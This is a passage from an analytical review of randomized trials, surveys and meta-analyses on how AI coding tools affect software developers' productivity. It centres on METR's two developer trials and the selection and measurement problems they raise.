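| Broad assumption | 66% | 13 to 963 minutes |
| Economics trials | 72% | 42 to 281 minutes |
| Medical trials | 77% | 50 to 243 minutes |

The ranges cover 95% of the probability. The economics and medical rows use the narrower of two versions of the analysis. In the wider version, the probability for the medical trials is 79%.

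These analyses reduce METR's estimated slowdown by only one or two percentage points. The 95% interval for the effect in this trial still starts at a slowdown of about 2%, which leaves less than a 3% chance that the true effect there was a speedup. This calculation assumes the randomized comparison is sound, so it doesn't account for dropped issues or an uneven order of work.

The probabilities of 66% to 79% need more caution, because they depend on how much the effect is assumed to vary between studies. There is no strong reason to expect the effects of coding tools to vary by the same amount as those of medical treatments. The reanalysis suggests that they may vary more, since AI only assists with some tasks and can take over others completely. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but it seems right that these 246 issues are decent evidence of a slowdown in METR's trial and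 weak evidence about the next trial. Further analysis of the same issues cannot strengthen the evidence about the next trial much, because observing how the effect varies between studies requires at least a second trial.

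## The repeat trial of late 2025 and its missing developers and tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in an update the following February, warning that they are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity (METR, 2026). The results suggest a speedup, but many of the developers and tasks that seemed to have the most to gain from AI are missing from the data.

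### Fifty-seven developers and two estimates

Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, or about 14 each. The median developer had ten years of experience. METR drew the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, less mature and more "greenfield" ones (new software with little existing code).

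The procedure hardly changed, but the tools were newer, more developers used agents, and METR paid participants $50 an hour instead of $150.

| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval | Time with AI allowed, if the task takes 100 minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
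| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. People have misread these figures in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if the developers were still 18% slower with AI. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warns about posts that cite the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

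In its text, METR calls the 18% a speedup, and the interval is consistent with that. In an analysis that uses logarithms, the estimate should be the same ratio away from each end of its interval. For a speedup, the estimate is 82 minutes and the interval is 62 to 109, so both ratios are about 1.3. With the signs reversed, the estimate would be 118 minutes and the interval 91 to 138, which gives unequal ratios of about 1.3 and 1.2.

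Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone rules out that AI made no difference. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 6%, with an interval from roughly −16% to +5%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February makes a stronger claim, describing the new data as suggesting that recent models "cause material acceleration". That may well be right, but the estimates alone don't establish it, and the claim also depends on METR's view of what is missing from the data and on its conversations with participants.

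The new developers had the smaller speedup, which is a little surprising because METR had thought that AI would help more on small, new projects. But the gap between −18% and −4% is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. On the log scale, the returning developers' estimate is about 0.37 below the original one, a little over twice the standard error of that difference. However, the original estimate covers 16 people and the later one only ten of them, who also chose their tasks under different conditions. The new developers were not in the first trial, so comparing their result with the original is less reliable still. Results of 82 and 96 minutes are also well within the ranges that *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* gave for another study with no improvement in the tools.

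### Developers who stayed away

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in a trial, but it provides no information about tasks that nobody submits or people who never join. Bias from these gaps is called a selection effect, and METR considers it the main reason to distrust the new estimates.

By late 2025, a growing share of developers said they would not give up AI on half their tasks. No one had objected to this condition when METR recruited for the first trial. When asked to return, one participant from the first trial felt torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much. A developer who did take part compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR concludes that the trial systematically missed the people with the highest expectations of AI.

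The pay cut probably made this worse. Suppose AI would save a developer an hour on a task, and she values her time at $100 an hour. If she is randomly assigned to work without AI, she has to work the extra hour. The payment more than compensates her for that hour at $150 but leaves her worse off at $50, and the more hours AI would have saved her, the more she loses by taking part. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that rising expectations of AI did more than the lower pay to keep people away. But both changed between the trials, so the drop in willingness to take part does not by itself show how much more useful developers found the tools.

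### Tasks that developers held back

The developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR gives no figure for how much work they left out.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take her an hour without AI. She submits 65 on which AI saves 5% of the time and withholds 35 on which it would save 60%.

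| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 submitted tasks | 65 | 61.75 | 5% |
| 35 withheld tasks | 35 | 14 | 60% |
| All 100 tasks | 100 | 75.75 | about 24% |

Apart from random error, a trial of the submitted tasks will find a saving of 5%. Recruiting a thousand more developers like her would not remove the bias, but would only make the estimate more precise for the tasks developers are willing to submit. The bias shrinks quickly if less work is missing. If she withheld only 10 of the 100 tasks, the true saving would be about 10.5%.

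The example also assumes that she knows which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants misjudged even the direction of AI's average effect. If AI would save only 5% on the withheld tasks as well, leaving them out would cause no bias. Selection can bias the result only if developers have some ability to tell which tasks AI speeds up more, though they don't need to know how much time it saves.

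### Evidence from the tasks that remained

The public data from the second trial allow a partial test of that ability, because developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the random assignment. An outside analysis found that AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, by 5% on the rest, and by 6% overall.

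This suggests that the forecasts contain some information, but the evidence is weak. The analyst first used the raw difference between the two forecasts and got odd results, then settled on the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, deliberately favouring one that produced a larger gap. The analysis also gives no confidence intervals. A developer can't expect to save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the threshold selects long tasks, and the gap may partly reflect a difference between long and short tasks.

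If AI saved 12% of the time on the 35 withheld tasks in the example instead of 60%, the true overall saving would be about 7%, close to the trial's 5%. The bias would be severe only if AI helped much more with the withheld tasks than with the most promising tasks that developers submitted. That is possible, since the participant who avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it was describing a 90% saving, although nobody timed those issues.

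The same analysis estimated an effect for each developer, using a hierarchical model like the one Reinhart suggested for the first trial. The average was a 7% reduction in time, and the largest individual reduction was 25%.

The analyst then tried a rough adjustment for the missing work, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. The adjustment treats every missing developer as having gained as much as the participant with the largest estimated gain, and adds about seven percentage points for missing tasks. The result is an overall reduction of around 20%. The analyst chose values that lean towards a high estimate, and acknowledges that no such calculation can correct for missing observations. The 20% is best read as an illustration of how far selection might move the answer if the missing cases resemble the upper end of the observed ones. It isn't an upper limit,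 since the people who stayed away could have gained more than anyone who took part.

### Unfinished tasks and agents running in parallel

Missing developers and withheld tasks limit which developers and tasks the estimate describes. Other problems affect the comparison between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks, though METR judges them less severe.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If people tend to abandon tasks that are going badly, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks will look too quick, and AI will look less useful than it was. The developer who finished none creates a second problem, because a simple regression can compare their AI-allowed times only with other people's work. If that developer always underestimates how long tasks take, the overruns will count against AI. The outside analysis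 found a 7% reduction with a separate baseline for each developer and 6% without, so this second problem probably had little effect on the average.

Agents create a more basic difficulty, because a developer can leave one running and do something else. Suppose a task takes 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer spends another 10 minutes checking the result. The task then takes 60 minutes from start to finish, 33% longer than by hand, but it takes only 20 minutes of the developer's active time, 56% less than by hand.

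Active time is the better measure if the developer did useful work on another task during those 40 minutes. If she watched the agent or browsed social media, the full hour may be more accurate. Several participants told METR that they had trouble reporting times for this kind of work. A developer who constantly switches between three running agents may not even know which task a given minute belongs to.

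Parallel work can also distort the comparison between the two conditions. A developer might do an AI-disallowed task by hand while an agent works on an AI-allowed task, and keep stopping to answer the agent's questions. These interruptions would lengthen the AI-disallowed task and make AI look better by comparison, biasing the estimate in the opposite direction from the selection effects.

Some developers also said that their finished work differed between conditions in ways such as code quality or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Completion time doesn't measure these differences.

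METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. That seems a reasonable judgement about which biases are largest, but the true speedup could still be lower, because errors in timing and differences in quality could push the estimates either way. It is easier to defend METR's more cautious claim that developers are probably sped up more than in early 2025, and that the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

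### Repairing the experiment

The update lists six directions for further research, three of which are new kinds of experiment.

The first is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Developers who would not give up AI completely for months might do so for a week, and higher pay would make it easier for them to submit the tasks they dread doing by hand. This addresses both selection effects and still studies developers doing their own work. But a short trial has little room for large projects, where agents may matter most, and METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

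In a fixed-task experiment, the researchers choose the task, so developers cannot withhold it, and each developer does it either with or without AI. But METR's first trial was informative largely because developers worked on real issues in code they had known for years, and it is difficult to write one task that suits the maintainers of many different projects. A fixed-task trial also needs more participants because it compares different people. Developers who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

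The remaining option is to randomize developers instead of tasks. Developers would withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. This design might also help with parallel agents, because researchers could compare what people finish in a month without dividing each hour between tasks. But they would need a fair measure of a month's output, and would lose the main advantage of timing tasks that developers defined in advance.

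None of these designs solves every problem. Higher pay and a shorter trial seem the most direct remedy for missing developers and tasks, but they don't address parallel work on their own. METR (2026), in a note on the records left by coding agents, suggests accommodating parallel work by letting participants work on several issues at once or giving them larger issues that suit several agents.

METR's other three proposals are to use observational data, questionnaires, and further tests of what agents can do alone. Testing agents avoids the difficulty of recruiting developers who will work without AI, but it doesn't measure how much time a person saves.

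### Transcripts and questionnaires

As of mid-November 2026, METR does not appear to have published another randomized trial of developers. Its *Notes*, a running list of its less formal research, contains several productivity studies since the update but no new trial. The evidence since then comes from cheaper methods.

The note on agents' records analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. One language model summarized long transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. To estimate the time staff spent, the analysis counted each ten-minute window in which they typed a message, and counted it only once even if several agents were running. This solves part of the timing problem.

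The estimated time without AI was between about 1.5 and 13 times the time spent with it, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, for several reasons:

- The transcripts include only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. If someone works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the overall gain is 2.5 times.
- People do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight labelled pull requests without it, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time.
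- The model that estimated the time without AI usually gave longer times than people did. METR checked it against only 34 human estimates, and it was typically within a factor of two or three.

The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. This fits the idea that a trial of one task at a time misses part of the benefit, but data from seven colleagues at one organization can't establish that running more agents causes larger savings.

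Selection affects this method in the opposite direction from the trial. The trial lost many of the tasks for which developers most wanted AI, while the transcripts consist almost entirely of such tasks. The true effect over a whole working week is probably somewhere between the trial's 4% reduction in time and the transcripts' thirteenfold saving, which is a wide range.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution about the self-reported gains.

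METR's checks raised some doubt about the survey answers. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of those contacted by email responded, so the survey also has a selection problem.

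### Which tasks should count

The difference between speed and value affects how to interpret the withheld tasks. METR (2026) illustrates this difference with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document.

The four documents and four pull requests that used to fill her eight-hour day now take six hours, a gain of 33% (eight divided by six). But she now has time for four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken her 12 hours without AI. By that measure, the gain is 50% (12 divided by eight). Her gain in value is somewhere between the two. The first figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, and the second is too high because it includes work that wasn't worth the time it took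 without AI.

The range widens if AI affects some tasks much more than others. In a second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones, and 124% in value under METR's assumption about how the engineer values the two kinds of work. The ordering holds only if people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task, and the first trial casts doubt on the second condition.

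METR suspects that the tasks in both of its trials fall somewhere between the old and new sets, because developers chose them without knowing whether they would have AI. So even if developers withheld no tasks, the trial would not have one obviously correct answer. In the invented example, AI truly saved 24% of the time across all 100 tasks. But if the developer would not have done many of the 35 withheld tasks without AI, that figure overstates how much more valuable her work has become.

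### Estimates from inside AI companies

Some of METR's later work is about how much AI speeds up research at the companies that develop it, where this distinction matters a great deal. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled individual researchers' effective output, even though coding is only part of their job. The argument depends on the assumptions that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with these assumptions and the conclusion. If agents write longer code for the same job, the eightfold increase overstates the extra work done.

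METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks much more closely at company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

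The assessment is more recent than the repeat trial and covers much stronger models. But it has no randomly chosen comparison group, and it measures a company's progress rather than the time a developer needs for a task. Outsiders also can't check much of it, since METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

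## What other randomized trials found

In most randomized trials by other groups, programmers finished sooner or produced more when they had AI, the opposite of what METR's first trial found. But these trials often measured something different from METR's. Some researchers timed programmers on a task written for the experiment. Others gave AI to some of a company's employees and counted the code they merged over the following weeks or months. Two more trials tested for later effects on the code or the programmer's skills.

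### Timing programmers on a set task

The most widely quoted figure in this field is also one of the oldest. In spring 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which then offered only autocomplete. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports that this group needed 55.8% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 21% to 89%. If the server took 100 minutes without Copilot, it would take about 44 minutes with it, with a confidence interval of 11 to 79 minutes.

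*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) notes that Copilot users were not significantly more likely to finish the task. GitHub researchers ran the trial, and *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) points out that it became marketing material but has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

The task probably suited Copilot. The programmers had no large codebase to understand, and public repositories contain many web servers for a model to learn from. The server also didn't have to meet a maintainer's style standards.

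In Google's trial, *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues timed 96 of the company's engineers on a C++ task resembling their normal work. One group had three AI features: code completion, "smart paste", which adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a feature that turns plain-language instructions into code. The other group had all three switched off. The engineers with AI took 21% less time on average.

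Borg and colleagues report that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the Google team accounted for how proficient the engineers were and how well they knew this kind of task. With fewer than a hundred people, one group can easily end up with somewhat better-prepared engineers by chance. The 21% estimate is therefore a reasonable best guess, but weak evidence that the true effect is above zero.

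In a third experiment, at ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved short algorithmic problems in Python over six weeks. Those using Copilot took about 42% less time. Borg and colleagues caution that the bank's paper leaves out some details of the method.

### Counting output in companies

Set tasks last a few hours at most, and researchers choose them. To study ordinary work, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, used trials lasting two to eight months that randomized access to Copilot among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that developers with Copilot in these trials completed 26.08% more tasks (essentially pull requests) per week, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

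That figure is closer to Google's when converted to time per task. If a developer completes 26% more tasks in the same number of hours, each task takes 1/1.26 as long, or about 21% less time. In the other direction, the 56% reduction in time in the web-server trial would mean 126% more tasks in the same hours, and METR's 19% slowdown would mean 16% fewer.

The conversion holds only if the developer spends all the saved time on more tasks of the same kind. But Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers spent only about 21% of their time coding. If Copilot cut coding time by 56%, it would free about 12% of the working week. A developer who spread that time proportionally across meetings, email and code would produce only about 13% more of everything. So a large effect in a laboratory is consistent with a modest one in a company.

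By the same arithmetic, Copilot would have to eliminate nearly all coding time to raise output by 26% for developers who code for a fifth of the week and spread their saved time evenly across all their work. So either the developers in this experiment put most of the saved time back into coding, or the number of pull requests rose for reasons other than speed.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a Microsoft study, lists three other field experiments. Two found no significant change in merged pull requests, and the third found the 26% rise. One of the two that found no significant change is a March 2024 report by the same economists who later found the rise. It appears to be the Copilot study described in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), with 1,663 developers at Microsoft and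 311 at Accenture. Their later paper adds a third company and more than doubles the sample, so the two reports shouldn't be counted as independent results. Developers differ so much in how many pull requests they merge that a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance in the smaller sample.

The remaining experiment, *Dear Diary*, took place at a large multinational software company with more than a billion lines of code, in files up to 35 years old. Butler and colleagues randomly gave Copilot to some engineers who had never used it, asked the others to avoid AI coding tools, and followed both groups for three weeks. The final sample included 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without, plus 42 existing users who carried on as before.

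The analysis used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the groups' changes over time rather than their final levels. If the Copilot group went from 3.0 to 3.5 pull requests and the other group from 2.8 to 3.2, the estimated effect would be 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1. This corrects for a gap that existed beforehand, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot.

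The actual estimate for pull requests was also 0.1, with a p-value of 0.9. This implies a standard error roughly eight times the estimate, so the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish a useful gain from a loss. It also lasted only three weeks, and some engineers spent part of that time on call, on holiday or planning. Those with access to Copilot reported using AI in only 56% of their diary entries.

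In addition, about a quarter of the control group tried AI despite their assignment, and about a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. Butler and colleagues dropped these people from the final sample, which partly undoes the randomization. For all these reasons, this trial is weak evidence against a gain of 26%.

### More pull requests without more work

If AI changes how much work developers include in each pull request, the two groups' pull request counts aren't comparable, even with random assignment.

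The number of merged pull requests can rise without any increase in output. If a developer who normally merges four pull requests a week starts using AI and splits one of them into two, she merges five, a 25% increase, for the same amount of work. Smaller pull requests may be easier to review, so this could be a good habit. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent changes.

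Mistakes can also raise the number of merged pull requests. The pandas fix that broke covariance needed a second pull request to repair it, so one correct fix would count as two merged pull requests. A tool that produced more errors like this could raise a company's count without improving its software.

Developers may also take on different work. One respondent to the Microsoft survey described making larger changes "that I never would have taken on in the past", such as dividing a huge test project into five files. That work may have been worth doing, but if nobody previously thought it worth the time, counting it as equal to an urgent bug fix overstates the gain. A weekly count also rises if developers work longer hours, or if they work faster by leaving more mistakes for reviewers to catch.

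Lines of code are even easier to inflate. In the first phase of *Echoes of AI*, which was not randomized, developers added the same feature to the same application. Those using AI added 643 lines on average and the others 216, but a few people account for that gap. The median was lower with AI, at 123 lines against 166. One developer, who pushed the AI to its limits, submitted 10,788 added lines for a feature that did no more than the task required. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library.

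Cui and colleagues had one rough check on quality, the share of builds that succeeded (a build turns source code into a runnable program). Borg and colleagues report that this share fell significantly at Accenture but showed no difference across the three companies combined. Build success is weak evidence of whether a change was worth making, and it can't show whether the developer split one change into two.

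Output counts can also understate AI's effect, because they miss any gains from developers writing more thorough tests or putting more into each pull request. A fixed outcome measure, such as time spent on a named issue, is clearly better for judging whether AI speeds up a given piece of work. But a company deciding whether to buy the tool cares about everything its developers get done, so the count has some value for that decision if someone also checks what is in the pull requests.

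### Effects on later work

AI could save time at first but slow down later work if it produces code that is hard for the next developer to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in an experiment that ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without it.

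In the randomized second phase, 75 new developers each received one of those solutions and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for AI-assisted code, so the trial found no clear effect. At the upper end, AI-assisted code would take about 22% longer to extend, which would matter to any company that maintains its software for years.

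The trial was too small to settle the question. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 developers in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but they had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting one. Many participants also worked in several sittings, so the analysis relies partly on their own estimates of how long they took.

The study randomly assigned solutions to the developers who extended them, but developers in the first phase chose whether to write with AI, and the AI group included more Java beginners. If beginners write code that is harder to extend, this imbalance would make AI's effect look worse than it was. The Bayesian analysis, which adjusts for Java skill, estimates that the next developer needed 12.6% less time to extend code by habitual AI users, but the plausible range runs from 46% less to 33% more.

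Using AI could also weaken programmers' skills. Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI, then tested them without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and did not finish significantly sooner. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30% lower. Those who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores, but participants chose how to use the tool, so this may reflect differences between the participants as much as the effect of delegating.

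Minutes per task and pull requests per week would not show this loss at the time, but it could slow the developer down months later, when something goes wrong in code she never quite understood.

| Trial | Participants | Tool | Outcome | Effect of AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | Copilot autocomplete | Time to write a web server | 56% less | 95% interval: 21% to 89% less |
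| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Three features built into Google's tools | Time on a C++ task | 21% less | Not significant after adjusting for proficiency and familiarity |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Copilot | Tasks completed per week | 26% more | Statistically significant |
| Butler and colleagues | 64 engineers at one company | Copilot | Pull requests, compared with the earlier trend | 0.1 more | p = 0.9 |
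| Borg and colleagues, second phase | 75 developers, mostly professional | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, used by the previous author | Time to extend the code without AI | Median 37 minutes less | 95% interval: 90 less to 38 more |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | AI assistance while learning | Score on a test without AI | 17% lower | p = 0.010 |

The Copilot and Google trials in the table examined autocomplete or chat, so they provide little direct evidence about the agents that many developers use now. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that all the existing productivity studies examine autocomplete or chat, which is slightly too strong because METR's developers often used Cursor's agent mode.

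### Combining the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 productivity estimates from 14 studies, ten of them randomized. The search ended on 5 December 2025, so the pool includes METR's first trial but not its repeat.

The studies measured minutes, commits and lines of code, which nobody can average directly. Maier and colleagues therefore converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations:

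g = J × (mean with AI − mean without AI) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the outcome, pooled across the two groups. For completion times, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive g always favours AI. J is a correction for small samples, approximately 1 − 3/(4n − 9), where n is the total number of people in the two groups. It shrinks the result by about 10% with ten people and by less than 2% with 52.

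The pooled estimate is g = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it. The results vary considerably by setting.

| Setting | Estimates | g | p | Randomized studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | below 0.001 | 7 of 7 |
| Enterprise | 4 | 0.19 | 0.448 | 2 of 3 |
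| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 16 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 10 of 14 |

METR's study is the only randomized one in the open-source row. The row's near-zero figure comes mostly from observational studies that counted commits, so it isn't independent experimental support for METR's result.

Maier and colleagues report an I² of 99%, which means that almost all the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.47, larger than the average effect of 0.33, so the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. The average is therefore not much help for predicting the result for a particular team.

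The comparison between settings has another weakness, because g depends on how much task times vary as well as on how much time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the average time from 100 minutes to 80 in two experiments. In the laboratory, everyone does the same task and the standard deviation is 25 minutes, so g is about 0.8. In the field, tasks range from ten-minute fixes to all-day jobs and the standard deviation is 100 minutes, so g is about 0.2, even though the saving is 20% in both. The gap between 0.73 and 0.19 is about this large, so it doesn't show that AI saves four times as much time in laboratories. The percentage savings do suggest some real decline, from 56% for a web server to 21% for Google's more realistic task.

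The laboratory studies also differ from the others in quality. Maier and colleagues rated all seven at high risk of bias. Across their sample, the reasons for such ratings included participants not following instructions and a widespread lack of preregistration. Studies at higher risk had an average g of 0.50, against 0.08 for those at lower risk, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Since laboratory setting and risk of bias are so closely linked, the meta-analysis can't show whether laboratories produce larger effects because the tasks are simpler or because the experiments are weaker.

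Two of the laboratory studies have an outsized influence on the result. One tested 24 people, only nine of them professional developers, and the other tested novices learning to program. The pooled g ranges from 0.24 to 0.38 depending on which study one leaves out, but it stays positive and significant, so the finding of some gain doesn't depend on any single study. The large trial by Cui and colleagues has less influence than its size suggests. The meta-analysis counts 3,535 participants, fewer than the 4,867 in that trial alone, so it must use only part of the trial's data.

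Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time by year of publication, and the pooled effect settled at about 0.33 instead of rising. They take this as a sign that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity. The evidence for that is thin because a running average changes slowly, many of the tools in the sample ran on GPT-3 or its relatives, and a paper's publication year is a poor guide to the model its participants used.

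Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, did not pool results because they judged the studies too varied for a statistical meta-analysis. Their systematic review found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, and a typical study uses about five of them. Even "completion time" can mean a stopwatch reading, a rating on a scale, a guessed percentage or a remark in an interview.

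In their summary of the direction of results, opinions and general impressions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. Maier and colleagues left out studies that relied on subjective measures, so this difference doesn't affect their average. The two reviews are compatible if one reads g = 0.33 as a sign that AI has helped more often than it has hindered in these studies, and not as the size of the benefit.

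### Why the results differ

Differences in developers' experience are the most common explanation for the differing results, but the evidence is mixed. Less experienced developers gained more in the trials by Peng and by Cui, and METR's very experienced maintainers took longer with AI. At Google, however, the more senior engineers did better with AI. In the meta-analysis, participants' level did not significantly explain the differences between studies (p = 0.138), though 16 estimates are too few to rule out an effect.

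Experience also gets mixed up with familiarity. *Agentic Delegation* says developers with short tenure gained more in Cui's experiment, but a developer who is new to a company may have programmed for decades without knowing its code. Participants in METR's first trial had plenty of both experience and familiarity, so that trial can't separate the two either. In the non-randomized phase of *Echoes of AI*, by contrast, one participant had 30 years of experience but hadn't written Java for 15, and believed the task would have taken much longer without AI.

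This makes familiarity a more convincing explanation than seniority. A developer who already knows where the bug is and how to fix it has less to gain from a tool that searches the code and suggests fixes. Still, unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee a speedup. The developers in Anthropic's trial worked with a library they had never used, and AI did not make them significantly faster.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* attributes the different results on the web server and METR's issues to task complexity. *Vibe Coding* similarly proposes that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, though it acknowledges that no study it reviewed was designed to test this. The idea fits the web-server trial and METR's first trial well, but the other trials less so. Cui's developers were doing their normal jobs at large companies, presumably often in old code, and still merged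 more pull requests. The smaller speedup among the new recruits in METR's repeat trial doesn't support the idea either.

Differences in outcome measure explain only part of the disagreement, because Peng, Google and METR all measured time and their estimates still range from 56% less with AI to 19% more. The measure matters most for the 26% increase in pull requests, because that result is the most sensitive to changes in how developers divide and choose their work. If a fifth of the extra pull requests came from developers splitting their work more finely, the gain would be closer to 21%, and it would take far more splitting than that to turn the gain into a slowdown.

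Improvements in the tools don't explain the pattern either, because the largest saving came with autocomplete tools from 2022, and the slowdown was found three years later with much stronger models.

Differences in the kind of task and in how well developers knew the code, taken together, seem to explain the time measurements best. The choice of outcome measure adds uncertainty to the company figures. This is a judgement from a handful of trials that differ in all these ways at once. A better test would give the same developers issues of similar size in two mature codebases, one they maintain and one they have never seen, and randomize AI access within each. A speedup only in the unfamiliar code would point to familiarity as the explanation, while a slowdown in both would point to the age and size of the codebases.

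## Time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing

According to the workflow-cost explanation, METR's developers slowed down because prompting, waiting, reviewing and repairing took longer than the coding and searching they replaced.

A competent tool could still slow a developer down. If a maintainer can type a fix in eight minutes but needs five minutes to explain it to an agent and five more to read the result, using the agent takes her two minutes longer, even if its fix is perfect.

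### Where the time went

To find out how the developers spent their time, METR had people label 128 of the trial's screen recordings. These ran to 143 hours, or 29% of all the hours the developers worked. METR asked for labellers who could program and had used Cursor's agent themselves. They marked what the developer was doing, at a resolution of about 10 seconds, using 27 detailed categories that fall into eight broad activities:

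- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- managing versions of the code and the software environment
- prompting an AI system
- waiting for its output
- reviewing that output
- idling or doing something else

After exclusions, METR had 74 recordings covering 84 hours of work. When AI was allowed, as it was in 44 of the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than in the other 30, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and idling. Becker and colleagues put waiting at about 4% of the time and reviewing and cleaning up AI output at about 9%.

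The time spent waiting and reviewing does not by itself account for the 19% slowdown. On an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, developers would spend about 5 minutes waiting and 11 reviewing. That total of about 16 minutes is less than the extra 19, and some of it replaced coding time instead of adding to the total. A full account would also add the time spent prompting and the extra idle time, then subtract any time developers saved on coding and searching.

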